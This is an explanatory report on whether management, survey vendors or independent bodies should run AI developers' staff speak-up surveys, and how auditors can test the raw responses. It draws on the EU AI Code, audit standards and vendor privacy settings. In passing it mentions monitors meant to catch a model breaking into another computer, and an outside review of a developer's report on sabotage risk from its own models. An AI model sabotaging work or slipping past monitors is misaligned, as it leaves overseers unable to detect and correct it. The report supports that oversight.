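# Independent administration of employee surveys and auditor access to raw responses at AI developers

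## What staff surveys show auditors and how the data is handled

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can survey their staff on whether they would feel able to raise a safety concern. Banks and health services already run similar surveys. An AI developer may also use the results as evidence. For example, it might tell an external auditor (an outside party that examines the company and reports a conclusion others may rely on) that 80% of staff are comfortable raising concerns, and offer this as a reason to think that problems with its models will come to light.

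The auditor then has to work out how far to trust the 80%. That depends on who chose the question, who decided which staff would receive it, and who turned several hundred answers into one number. Management could have done these jobs, or a survey vendor that the employer pays, or the auditor or another independent body. The auditor usually sees only the final number, and its value also depends on whether the auditor can check the individual answers.

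### From the decision to run a survey to the reported percentage

A staff survey goes through roughly eight steps. The right-hand column of the table gives the usual position of an outsider with no special right of access.

| Step | Who could be in charge | What an outsider normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | HR, an executive, the board, an auditor | That a survey took place, if the company mentions it |
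| Writing the questions | HR, a vendor with a standard question bank, outside researchers | The headline question, sometimes in paraphrase |
| Drawing up the invitation list | Nearly always HR, from payroll records | A response rate, without the list behind it |
| Collection | HR, a vendor, an independent body | The opening and closing dates |
| Storage | Whoever runs the survey software | At most, the privacy notice that staff received |
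| Cleaning | An analyst at the company or the vendor | Nothing |
| Aggregation | Usually the same analyst | Percentages for the whole company, perhaps by division |
| Reporting | HR, legal or communications staff | The finished summary |

The contract or internal memo that commissions a survey normally determines who owns the answers and who receives the results. If it doesn't give an auditor access, the auditor has to negotiate for it afterwards, when the company already knows what the answers look like.

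What the 80% means depends on how the questions are worded. Being comfortable raising concerns is only one part of what regulators mean by a speak-up culture. In guidance about audit firms, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) describes it as a workplace where people feel safe sharing concerns, expect the firm to support them, don't fear retaliation, and feel certain that raising a concern will lead to corrective action. Someone could be comfortable telling a manager about a problem but sure that the manager will do nothing, and a survey with a single question on comfort would count that person as a success. The staff survey of the National Health Service (NHS) in England avoids this by asking separately about reporting, speaking up and whether the organisation acts, according to *We are not getting safer* (2024), a report on what the survey's results mean for patient safety.

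A hypothetical company with 1,200 employees and 300 contractors shows how the remaining steps produce a figure. HR draws the invitation list from payroll, which leaves out the contractors, even though some of them test models. Of the 1,200 people invited, 660 answer. An analyst removes 30 responses that look like duplicates or were abandoned halfway, which leaves 630. Of those, 504 chose "agree" or "strongly agree" on the comfort question, so the analyst reports 80%.

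The same 504 people are 42% of those invited and 34% of everyone who works there. All three percentages are accurate, but the company would naturally report the 80% figure, and an auditor who sees only "80% of staff" can't tell which group it is based on.

Real surveys, even large, well-established ones, leave similar gaps. In the 2023 NHS survey, 707,460 of 1.4 million employees responded, just over half. The Irish Banking Culture Board, an industry body, received answers from 10,648 people, almost half the staff of its five member banks. Its best-known result is that, among respondents who had a concern to raise, the share comfortable speaking up rose 10 points to 69%. This is arguably the better measure, since people who have never had a concern are guessing how they would feel, but it rests on fewer people than the total suggests. If a fifth of respondents had had a concern (an invented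 proportion), the 69% would be based on about 2,100 people out of a workforce of more than 21,000.

A survey with a response rate near one half can still be useful, but an auditor has to ask who didn't respond, because staff who are nervous about raising a concern may also be nervous about a questionnaire on the subject.

Averages can also hide the groups an auditor most needs to find. *We are not getting safer* recommends that NHS England address discrepancies in the answers on patient safety and speaking up, specifically those concerning ambulance trusts and the ethnic background of respondents. A single national percentage would not have shown either. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a team of forty people who run dangerous-capability tests, inside a company of several thousand whose sales and support staff have no reason to feel afraid.

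### Individual answers, averages and anonymity

The invented company's analyst worked from item-level responses, also called raw responses. These are stored in a file with one row per respondent and one column per question, before any averaging or exclusion. One row might look like this, with answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Code | Division | Time at company | Office | Comfortable raising a concern about model risk | Knows which channel to use | Comment |
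|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | Model training | Under 1 year | London | 2 | 4 | Depends who is asking |

Aggregate results are percentages or averages for groups, with no individual rows. Respondent 0412 is counted in a line such as "Model training: 150 answers, 70% comfortable" as one of the 45 people who did not agree. The line doesn't show whether those 45 were neutral or strongly opposed, whether they were mostly new staff, or what they wrote in the comment box.

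With the raw file and the cleaning rules, an auditor can recompute the 80%, restore the 30 deleted entries to see if the result changes, and regroup the answers by team or length of service. An auditor who has only the aggregates can do little more than check that the percentages add up.

The raw file also puts employees at risk of being identified. Row 0412 has no name in it, but if only one person joined the London training team in the past year, any colleague could work out who wrote it. The terms companies use for privacy therefore need some care. In an anonymous survey, nobody can link an answer to a person, including the custodian, who holds the raw responses and controls access to them. In a confidential survey, the custodian could make the link but promises not to disclose it. Pseudonymised data counts as confidential because a separate key file connects the code on each response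 to a person.

Many surveys that companies describe as anonymous are only confidential. If every employee gets a personal link and reminders go only to people who haven't answered, the software is tracking who has answered and may well be able to connect people to their answers. A survey with one shared link, no login and no stored network addresses comes much closer to anonymity.

The surveys that protect staff most strongly in this way can be the hardest to verify afterward. With a shared link, one person can answer several times, and nobody can contact a sample of respondents to confirm that the responses came from real employees. The auditor therefore has to rely more on having watched the collection or on trusting whoever ran it.

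### The EU Code of Practice

These details matter at AI developers now because a European code of practice treats staff surveys as evidence. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to the few companies whose models the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause.

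Signatories undertake in the chapter's Commitment 8 to promote "a healthy risk culture", as quoted in Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025). Measure 8.3 lists example indicators of such a culture. One of them, in the text of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks". The same point also requires that staff know the channels for raising concerns and understand the company's safety framework, its published policy for managing severe risks.

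This is more specific than the figure in the opening example. It covers three findings, only one of which is comfort. It also concerns systemic risks, so responses to a general engagement survey item like "I can speak my mind at work" don't really address it. An engineer may complain freely about deadlines but still hesitate to write that a model should not ship.

In other respects the measure is very loose. The indicator is a favourable survey result, but the list of indicators uses "and/or", so a company whose survey comes out badly could leave it out and point to others, such as yearly reminders about its whistleblower policy. Another indicator, that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on the reports, gives an auditor something to compare the survey with. If 80% of staff say they are comfortable and the channel has received nothing in two years, the auditor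 should ask why, though there might be an innocent explanation.

Measure 8.3 doesn't specify who runs the survey, who holds the answers or who may read them. The glossary defines "independent external" as a person or body that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free of its control in reaching conclusions, but the measure doesn't apply this term to the surveys. A company's HR department could run the survey and keep the responses itself and still satisfy the wording, provided the survey was anonymous.

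There is also no clear duty to show anyone the responses. Measure 10.1 lists records that companies must keep ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, and retain for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The list covers the model's architecture, its integration into other systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, but not survey data.

Companies must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so they can demonstrate adherence on request. Since the glossary counts governance measures under Commitment 8 as mitigations, the AI Office could plausibly ask how a company surveyed its staff. It is much less clear whether it could ask for the raw responses, and the ten-year rule doesn't obviously cover them. A company might delete them once it had finished the summary.

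### The White House accord and the developers' own frameworks

In the United States, a separate agreement is about to bring external auditors into the same companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine reported that each company is to set up four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.

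The companies have since agreed on dates at a meeting with members of the administration's AI task force, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

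The accord does not require companies to give these auditors any evidence from staff. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of all four layers, and none of it covers employees, surveys or the raising of concerns. Auditors are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the document is not legally binding, sets no detailed standard for what auditors must test, and names no auditors. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

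Staff surveys are relevant to the accord's controls as a supplement to testing them. Testing is the direct way to check whether a monitoring system catches a model that breaks into another computer, and an auditor could reasonably decide that the percentage of staff who feel comfortable raising concerns adds little. But tests cover only the failures that testers think of. Engineers who work with a monitor every day may know that it misses a whole category of behaviour, and the auditor will only hear of it if they are willing to say so.

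The developers' own safety frameworks give auditors little to compare survey results with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes risk culture, was 20%, although a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board.

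The assessment found only one mention of employee surveys, in xAI's framework, where the company planned to ask staff to forecast AI progress. Their answers would not show whether they would report a problem, since an employee can forecast accurately and still be afraid of a manager.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company may survey its staff every quarter even if its framework doesn't say so. Companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes weakening them without explanation, and the scores describe the 2025 versions. Unless a company has since added a survey commitment, an auditor who starts work in January 2027 will find no published commitment on who runs the survey, what it covers or how long the answers are kept, and will have to settle those points in the audit contract.

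## The case for management running the survey

A company that surveys its own staff can act on the answers, while an outside body can only recommend changes and wait for the company to act. If the London model-training team is nervous about raising concerns, HR can look at who manages the team, change how it escalates problems and ask the same people again six months later.

Management also knows details that would take an outsider months to learn, such as what staff call the reporting channel, which teams merged in the spring, and which contractors sit with the people who test models. These details change quickly at AI developers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) mention in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth like that can create new teams and reporting lines long before the next scheduled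 audit.

A company that runs its own survey can ask the same question in the same words for years. A single result of 80% is hard to interpret, but a fall from 80% to 68% after a reorganisation is worrying whatever the wording. A company that hands its survey to a new outside body every few years may lose that comparison. If a company already runs an annual engagement survey, adding a few questions costs almost nothing.

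The best argument specific to AI developers is probably security. An engineer who explains in the comment box why she didn't report a problem may describe the flaw in the monitoring system that worried her. Gomez and colleagues rate such "operational information" as medium to high in sensitivity because it can expose weak controls and failures to escalate. If the company runs the survey, the comments stay on its own systems.

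Anthropic has already relied on a company-run staff survey in a risk assessment, though on a different subject. It argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this finding rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests. With 16 respondents, one person's answer changes a percentage by about six points, so a reviewer would want to see every response.

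### How financial auditors test a company's own figures

Management's case does not require anyone to take its word for the results. Financial auditors routinely rely on information that the company produced, and they have rules for testing it. The main American rule is the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The current text applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. It tells auditors who use company-produced information to do two things:

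- test its accuracy and completeness, or else test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness;
- evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose of the audit.

The international standard, ISA 500, has nearly the same requirement. The UK edition, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500 Audit Evidence* (2025), gives the example of an auditor who checks revenue by multiplying standard prices by recorded sales volumes. The check works only if the price list is accurate and the sales records are complete.

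Under AS 1105, information from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than information from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get second-hand. Company information is also more reliable when the controls over it work. Under the standard, asking company personnel is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control is effective, so an HR director's assurance that the survey was fair would be weak evidence.

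Auditors often do this testing badly. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), about 17% of the comment forms from each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described insufficient testing of company-produced or similar data. A comment form is the inspectors' first notice to an audit firm of a deficiency, so this is not 17% of audits. In one example similar to a staff survey, some auditors did not test the employee data that a company's specialists used to estimate its pension liability.

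The international rule may get stricter. The *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the IAASB, which writes the international standards, is open for comment until 15 December 2026. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, says auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas the present text only asks them to consider it. The draft also lists "absence of bias" among the attributes of reliable information. That would suit surveys, since a percentage can be arithmetically correct and still use the most flattering base. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final text. The new rules would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, or roughly mid-2029.

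All of these standards govern audits of financial statements. Neither the EU Code nor the White House accord requires an AI developer's auditor to follow them, so they would apply only if the audit contract adopted them.

### The same tests on a survey

The invented company from the previous section reported the 80% figure after removing 30 of the 660 answers it received. Its auditor could test it in four steps.

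The auditor first obtains every version of the questionnaire, including drafts, translations and earlier years' versions, along with any rules that show certain questions only to certain divisions. The auditor then compares these with what staff saw, which is easiest with a test invitation while the survey is open. If a question about retaliation appeared in the March draft but was gone by April, the auditor can ask who removed it.

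Next, the auditor compares the invitation list with payroll. Here both lists have the same 1,200 names and omit the 300 contractors. The match shows only that HR invited everyone on the payroll, so the auditor should also compare the invitations with a list that HR doesn't keep, such as the accounts with access to unreleased models.

The third step is to compare the exported file with the platform's log, which should show a number and a time for each submission and any later edit. Looking up each row of the file in the log exposes invented or altered answers, and looking up each logged submission in the file exposes deleted ones.

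A random sample can miss small changes to the responses. If someone had changed seven of the 660 rows from "disagree" to "agree", adding about one point to the result, a random sample of 60 rows would miss all seven about half the time. If they had changed 33 rows, adding about five points, the sample would include at least one of them 96% of the time. Both files are electronic, and AS 1105 gives automation as a reason to test a whole population, so the auditor may as well compare all 660 rows.

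Last, the auditor recomputes the published percentages from the raw file, with and without the 30 deleted responses. The result falls to 76% if all 30 people answered the question and none was comfortable, and rises to 81% if all 30 were comfortable. The auditor can therefore report that the deletions could not have turned a bad result into a good one.

None of this requires names, provided the log identifies submissions by number, but the log and the raw file must still exist when the auditor arrives. Under ISA 500, auditors may have to ask a company to keep electronic information that it would otherwise discard. For a survey, the auditor should ask before it opens.

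An auditor could test the company's controls instead of recomputing the numbers, by checking who can edit responses, who approves the cleaning rules and whether the platform records changes. This suits a survey that runs every quarter. For an annual one, recomputing is probably less work and more convincing.

AS 1105 also covers files that reach the auditor through the company. If an outside firm collects the answers and HR forwards them, the auditor should find out how HR received and processed the file, and then either test whether anyone modified it or test the controls that would prevent modification.

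### Internal audit

Internal audit could do much of this checking, though the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave on this point suggest that many developers would have to build the function first. Reuters reports that the accord's signatories have at least agreed to form their internal team by 31 December 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, the team must also check that the problems it finds get fixed.

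Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit function. The second column of the table applies their options to a survey.

| Staffing | Who would read the raw survey file | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The company's own audit team | Data stays inside, and auditors know how the company really works | Outsiders may see the company as marking its own homework |
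| Co-sourced | The internal head of audit, and outside specialists as far as the head allows | Outsiders take part visibly while the most sensitive files stay with employees | Unclear ownership of findings unless the roles are well defined |
| Outsourced | An outside firm | Quick to set up, and looks the most independent | Sensitive data leaves the company, and the firm may also sell it consultancy |

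Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a head of audit inside the company who can bring in specialists. For a survey, internal audit could hold the raw file, keeping it from the managers whom staff are describing, and an outside specialist could rerun the numbers. Internal audit shouldn't also write the questions, because it would then be reviewing its own work. Gomez and colleagues raise the same concern about auditors who move from safety teams and then check controls they recently helped to design.

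They also sort the information auditors may need into four types: structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (how a process is meant to work), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (model weights, logs). The questionnaire and cleaning rules would count as procedural, and the raw responses are closest to operational. They argue that without operational information, an audit can confirm that a control is well designed but not that it works. An auditor who saw the questionnaire but not the responses would be in that position.

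Companies can give auditors limited access to raw survey responses. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, tiered access and monitored, time-limited sessions. OpenAI has already given Apollo Research, an outside testing group, time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models, which is among its most sensitive material. A company that can do this could presumably give auditors similar access to 660 rows of survey answers.

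Weaker arrangements are also possible. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. For a survey, internal audit would recompute the 80% and the external auditor would ask how internal audit did so. That is better than a press release, but the external auditor should offer only limited assurance on the figure.

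### The question nobody asked

The main objection is that all of these tests start from what the company chose to collect. A survey could pass every one of them without asking about systemic risk. For example, it might ask only whether staff feel able to speak up in meetings, and the auditor could still confirm that the whole workforce was invited, the responses were intact and the calculations were correct.

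Auditors face the same problem with company debts. ISA 500 explains that an auditor can check whether a company has overstated its debts by testing the ones in its books. Those tests won't find debts the company left out, so the auditor has to look at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments. A survey leaves fewer records of this kind. Drafts may show that someone deleted a question, but there is no record of a question that nobody wrote.

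The auditor can still refuse to rely on the survey. Company information has to be precise and detailed enough for the audit's purpose, and a question about meetings isn't precise enough to support a claim about reporting dangerous models. Refusing protects readers of the audit report from a misleading number, but the auditor doesn't learn whether staff are afraid.

Management's best reply is to let the auditor put a fixed block of questions inside the company's own survey. The company would keep its platform, its invitation process and its other questions. The auditor would write perhaps five items, with the wording, order and answer scale set in the audit contract, for example:

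- I would be comfortable raising a concern about severe risks from our models.
- I know which channels I could use.
- If I raised a concern, the company would act on it.
- I would not suffer for raising it.
- In the past year I had such a concern and did not raise it.

The first two follow the EU Code's indicator, and the next two come from the FRC's account of a speak-up culture. The last is probably the most useful because it is the only one about what people did rather than how they expect to feel.

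The block should come first in the survey, so that the company's questions can't influence the answers, and it should go to contractors as well. The contract should require the company to disclose the result for every item, because the Code would otherwise let it leave out a bad one. If several developers used the same block, an auditor could compare their results, which is impossible while each company words its own questions. Financial auditors do something similar when they control the letters that ask a client's bank to confirm a balance.

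If a company refuses the block, the auditor can still count the refusal as evidence under ISA 500. But the accord appears to let companies pick their own auditors, so a company that dislikes the questions could look for an auditor who doesn't ask them.

The block has other weaknesses. Management still decides when the survey goes out and writes the email that introduces it, and a survey sent the week after bonuses may get better results than one sent the week after layoffs. Fixed questions also become familiar, so managers can coach their teams to give favorable answers. An outsider may also not know what to ask. Engineers who know of a gap in a monitor might tick "comfortable" because no item mentions monitors. An open question at the end, asking what the survey should have covered, would catch some of these omissions.

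Even with better wording, the company also still holds the answers. The engineer who was unsure about reporting a problem to her managers would be telling them so on their own software.

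## The case for an outside survey vendor

The main selling point of a survey vendor is that the managers whom staff may be nervous about never handle the answers. The vendor Perceptyx tells survey takers that nobody in their organisation can see individual responses or who has responded, and that it holds the data as a third party to ensure this. Its competitor Culture Amp says in Comparably's *Culture Amp FAQs* that part of its aim "as an external party" is to give staff confidence that the results are confidential. Some employers write the arrangement into a contract. According to the University of Sussex's *Survey confidentiality*, only the university's vendor, People Insight, sees the raw data, and the contract covers the data's security.

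Vendors assume that staff are more candid with an outsider. This is plausible, but testing it requires experiments. Even if staff answer the same way whoever asks, a vendor's software can enforce rules that an HR department would otherwise have to follow through self-discipline.

The most important rule is a minimum group size. By default, Microsoft Viva Glint, a large survey platform, shows scores only for groups of at least five respondents and comments only for groups of at least ten, according to Microsoft's *Manager Quick Guide*. It also limits filters that could expose individuals. Without those limits, a manager who saw the average for a team of six and the average for five of its members could work out the sixth person's answer.

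On Glint's user forum, an administrator with the username natalie.wolfson asked whether a colleague could see feedback about herself from groups that had fallen below the minimum, and was told that neither of them could. It is much easier for an HR analyst to refuse a senior executive if the software already blocks access to the data.

The minimum group size doesn't protect people who all give the same answer. If all five members of a team choose "strongly disagree", the average is 1 and their manager knows how each of them answered.

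### What the client's administrators can see and change

These rules work well against line managers but less well against the client's own administrators, usually a few people in HR, who set up the survey and its questions.

Microsoft defines raw survey responses as unaggregated answers tied directly to the person who gave them. Glint administrators can export them by default. The exported file shows when each person completed the survey, to the second, and the administrator can add details from the company's employee records. A Glint export could easily reveal more than row 0412 in the earlier example, which contained only a code, a division, an office and a length of service.

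The default statement in Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* warns staff that a limited number of people at their employer will have access to their identifiable responses. However, the client's administrators can replace that statement with their own wording, according to a Microsoft customer notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Viva Glint*. They can also edit the reporting thresholds, according to Microsoft's guide to advanced settings, although Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds* gives a minimum of three responses for confidential surveys.

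Culture Amp makes the client opt in before launch, but the file is just as revealing.

| | Microsoft Viva Glint | Culture Amp |
|---|---|---|
| Export of individual answers | Available unless the client switches it off | Available only if the client enables it before launch |
| Who can export | The client's administrators | Users with the "survey data analyst" role |
| Link to a person | Answers tied to the survey taker, plus employee details the administrator selects | Email address or employee ID |
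| Warning to staff | In the confidentiality statement, which the client can rewrite | In the survey's reporting rules |
| If the client leaves | It can take raw responses only from surveys that had the export on | It is mainly responsible for exporting its own data |

Some products explicitly give administrators more access to answers than managers have. Quantum Workplace's *Survey Design & Customization* describes a "Mixed" setting that keeps answers confidential in the survey's reports but lets full administrators see individual answers.

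Even with the export off, an employer can find out who gave an answer on Glint. Microsoft will identify a survey taker in "Extreme Circumstances", which cover illegal activity, suspected fraud, threats to someone's safety, and compliance with the law. The employer alone decides whether one of these applies, and Microsoft's *Request identification of a Viva Glint survey taker in Extreme Circumstances* states that Microsoft does not independently evaluate the request. If an engineer comments that she has thought about taking a safety problem to a journalist, an employer reading these terms aggressively might treat that as suspected illegal activity.

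### Getting the responses to an auditor

Either export setting on Glint causes a problem for an auditor. If the export is on, HR can read answers and trace them to individuals, and staff who read the default notice will know this. If it is off, Microsoft can't pass the responses to a third party, and the client permanently loses access to them except in Extreme Circumstances. Nobody can change the setting once a survey is live. A developer could turn the export off to protect its staff and then have only averages to show an auditor.

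Culture Amp offers a compromise. After a survey closes, the client can request a de-identified extract of individual answers, but only one per survey and with only one demographic, such as department or location. With the department extract, an auditor could recompute the invented company's 80% and break it down by division, but couldn't tell whether the nervous people in model training were mostly new staff. If HR has already requested the extract by location, the auditor can't get one by department.

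Culture Amp requires a data transfer agreement when a client shares sensitive data externally, and it completes most transfers within a week of the last approval. To avoid delays, an auditor should get the agreement signed before the survey opens.

An auditor might be able to get survey responses from Glint without going through HR. Visier's *Microsoft Viva Glint* explains how Visier, an outside analytics platform, can extract raw Glint data once the client's administrator adds it to a list of authorised applications. An auditor's software could presumably connect in the same way. The responses would then come directly from the vendor's system, which the PCAOB's standard treats as more reliable than a file that HR forwards. But data export would have to be turned on and the client would have to approve the connection.

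An auditor who does get a Glint file should expect it to differ from the dashboard. Microsoft counts blank surveys as responses in its portal but leaves them out of the export, so if the portal showed 660 responses and the file had 652 rows, eight blank surveys might fully explain the difference. Changes to the employee records behind the survey would be more worrying. Glint lets administrators update those records after a survey closes to correct the reports. In the invented company's model-training division, 105 of 150 respondents were comfortable raising a concern. An administrator who moved 20 of the other 45 to a different division would raise the result from 70% to 81% without changing any answers.

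Logs are the obvious protection against HR misusing its access to the survey platform. Culture Amp lists all raw-data exports on an audit log page, so an auditor could check whether HR had downloaded the identifiable file. A log of edits to questions and employee records would be more useful, and the auditor should ask any vendor whether it keeps one and how long it retains the entries.

### The paying client

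An obvious objection is that the vendor works for the company whose culture the survey measures. According to Microsoft's *Access Viva Glint raw survey responses*, the customer remains the data controller (legally, the party that decides how personal data is used), and Microsoft blocks or allows access on the customer's instructions.

A vendor with thousands of clients is unlikely to alter answers to please one of them, because it would lose far more from a scandal over faked results than from one cancelled contract. But even if the vendor reports every answer accurately, a client can get a flattering result by choosing the questions, leaving contractors off the invitation list and sending the survey out just after bonuses.

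Such a vendor would probably not qualify as independent under the EU Code's glossary. One client's fees may matter little to a large vendor, but the client still decides what the vendor asks and whom it reports to.

Microsoft is an odd case because it also signed the Code as an AI developer. If it surveys its own staff on Glint, the vendor and the employer are the same company. If a rival developer uses Glint, its engineers are writing about their safety worries on a competitor's servers. Microsoft's terms may prevent it from reading the responses, but staff might not find that reassuring.

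### What a SOC 2 report covers

Vendors often answer questions about trust with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the vendor's controls and gives an opinion on them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created this type of report for firms that handle other companies' data. The examination always covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

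An auditor who receives a vendor's SOC 2 report should check that it is Type 2, that the period it covers includes the weeks when the survey was open, and that the vendor included the processing integrity category. That category covers whether the system processes data completely and accurately, so it bears on whether 504 "agree" answers out of 630 were correctly reported as 80%. A vendor can have a good SOC 2 report without it.

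The report usually also lists controls that the vendor expects its clients to operate, such as deciding who gets administrator rights, but the accounting firm doesn't test those at each client. The report therefore doesn't cover the weaknesses most relevant to a staff survey, such as an HR administrator who exports identifiable answers or moves people between divisions.

The accounting firm also does not check whether the survey was fair. A vendor could pass every control even if its client had left 300 contractors out of the survey and asked only about speaking up in meetings.

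It also matters who vouched for the vendor. A breach at Anthropic gave outsiders access to its restricted model Claude Mythos. Tom's Hardware traced it to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and traced that one to a breach at the software supplier LiteLLM. The LiteLLM breach allegedly happened because another firm, Delve, had given LiteLLM fake security credentials.

### The NHS Staff Survey

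England's NHS Staff Survey uses contractors too, but the employers don't control the questions. NHS England, which leads the health service, owns the survey and has run it every year since 2003, according to the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *NHS Staff Survey 2025 FAQ* (2025). The Coordination Centre, part of the research charity Picker Institute Europe, designs the questionnaire, publishes guidance, coordinates delivery and produces the reports, according to a procurement notice on Contracts Finder (2023). Contractors handle the fieldwork. For example, the health-data company IQVIA ran the 2025 survey of NHS England's own staff, and NHS England (2026) reports a completion rate of 66%, its highest so far.

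A hospital that does badly on a core question can't quietly drop it the next year. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre also publishes each year's edits. Its *Changes to the 2026 NHS Staff Survey questionnaire* (2026) lists a new question on whether the respondent manages other staff, new wording for question 10a, and a much shorter introduction. At the invented company, an auditor would have had to compare the March and April drafts to learn that a question about retaliation had been removed.

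According to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and other care providers, uses the survey results to help decide where to inspect and what to look at. This makes the survey more useful, but it also gives managers a reason to coach staff on their answers.

The arrangement has a weakness because NHS England leads the system it surveys. It published its own 2025 results on the same day the rest of the NHS received theirs, which gives it some protection against the charge of favouring itself. The survey is also less anonymous than it sounds. It was extended to general practice in recent years, and SSLMCs, which represents general practitioners, explains that each employee there receives a personalised questionnaire and that answers are "anonymous to employers". Picker, which collects the data, could probably link many answers to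 people, so the survey is confidential rather than anonymous.

Central coordination is fairly cheap. Picker's three-year contract from April 2023 was worth £1,694,578, or about £565,000 a year. The 2023 survey drew 707,460 responses, so coordination cost roughly 80p per response, excluding the contractors' own charges. If the six signatories of the White House accord split the same annual sum, each would pay about £94,000, a trivial amount for any of them.

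NHS England's authority is harder to copy. General practices now have to take part because their NHS contracts require it, and nobody has a comparable contract with the AI developers.

### Another way into the company

A vendor also gives attackers another place to look for a developer's secrets. On 8 October 2026 Cathedral, an American security startup, got into Anthropic's internal systems through third-party business software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, its human researchers had failed for several days before deploying AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

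Anthropic says Cathedral accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems and compromised contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but did not reach source code or model weights. The company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers, and Anthropic accuses it of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

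서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고"*, add that Anthropic noticed the intrusion on 10 October and obtained Cathedral's written confirmation that it would delete the data and stop using it. Anthropic notified South Korea's privacy regulator on 31 October and its customers on 7 November. Korean law generally allows 72 hours for each notice, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란*, and the regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November. Anthropic did not answer the reporters' questions about the delay.

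These accounts don't mention staff survey answers, but survey platforms are the same kind of business software and draw on the same employee records. If Cathedral had reached a survey platform, an engineer might have waited weeks to learn that a stranger had read her survey comments.

The intrusion counts against company-run surveys almost as much, because few HR departments write their own survey software. The number of copies probably matters more than who runs the survey. If only the vendor holds the responses, as at Sussex, they can be stolen from only one place. When HR exports the file, it puts a second copy on the company's HR systems, which are among the systems Cathedral entered. An auditor who downloads the file creates a third copy.

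A developer can make each copy of the responses less useful to a spy. A spy learns little from seeing that respondent 0412 chose 2 on a five-point scale, but could learn a lot from a comment about which behaviours a monitor misses. In the questionnaire, the developer could ask staff to leave technical details out of the comment box and send them through a secure reporting channel instead.

Deleting old responses also helps, but it can leave the auditor with nothing to check. Glint clients can set how long the platform keeps survey data, and anything older may be deleted, according to a Microsoft notice that PupuWeb reproduces. A developer that chooses a short period for security reasons should agree with its auditor, before the survey opens, on the earliest date for deleting any data.

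## The case for the auditor or another independent body running the survey

Financial auditors can check how much cash a company has by writing to its bank. The reply is only useful if the company can't intercept it. An auditor who sends the letter and receives the reply through the finance director learns little more than what the finance director already claimed.

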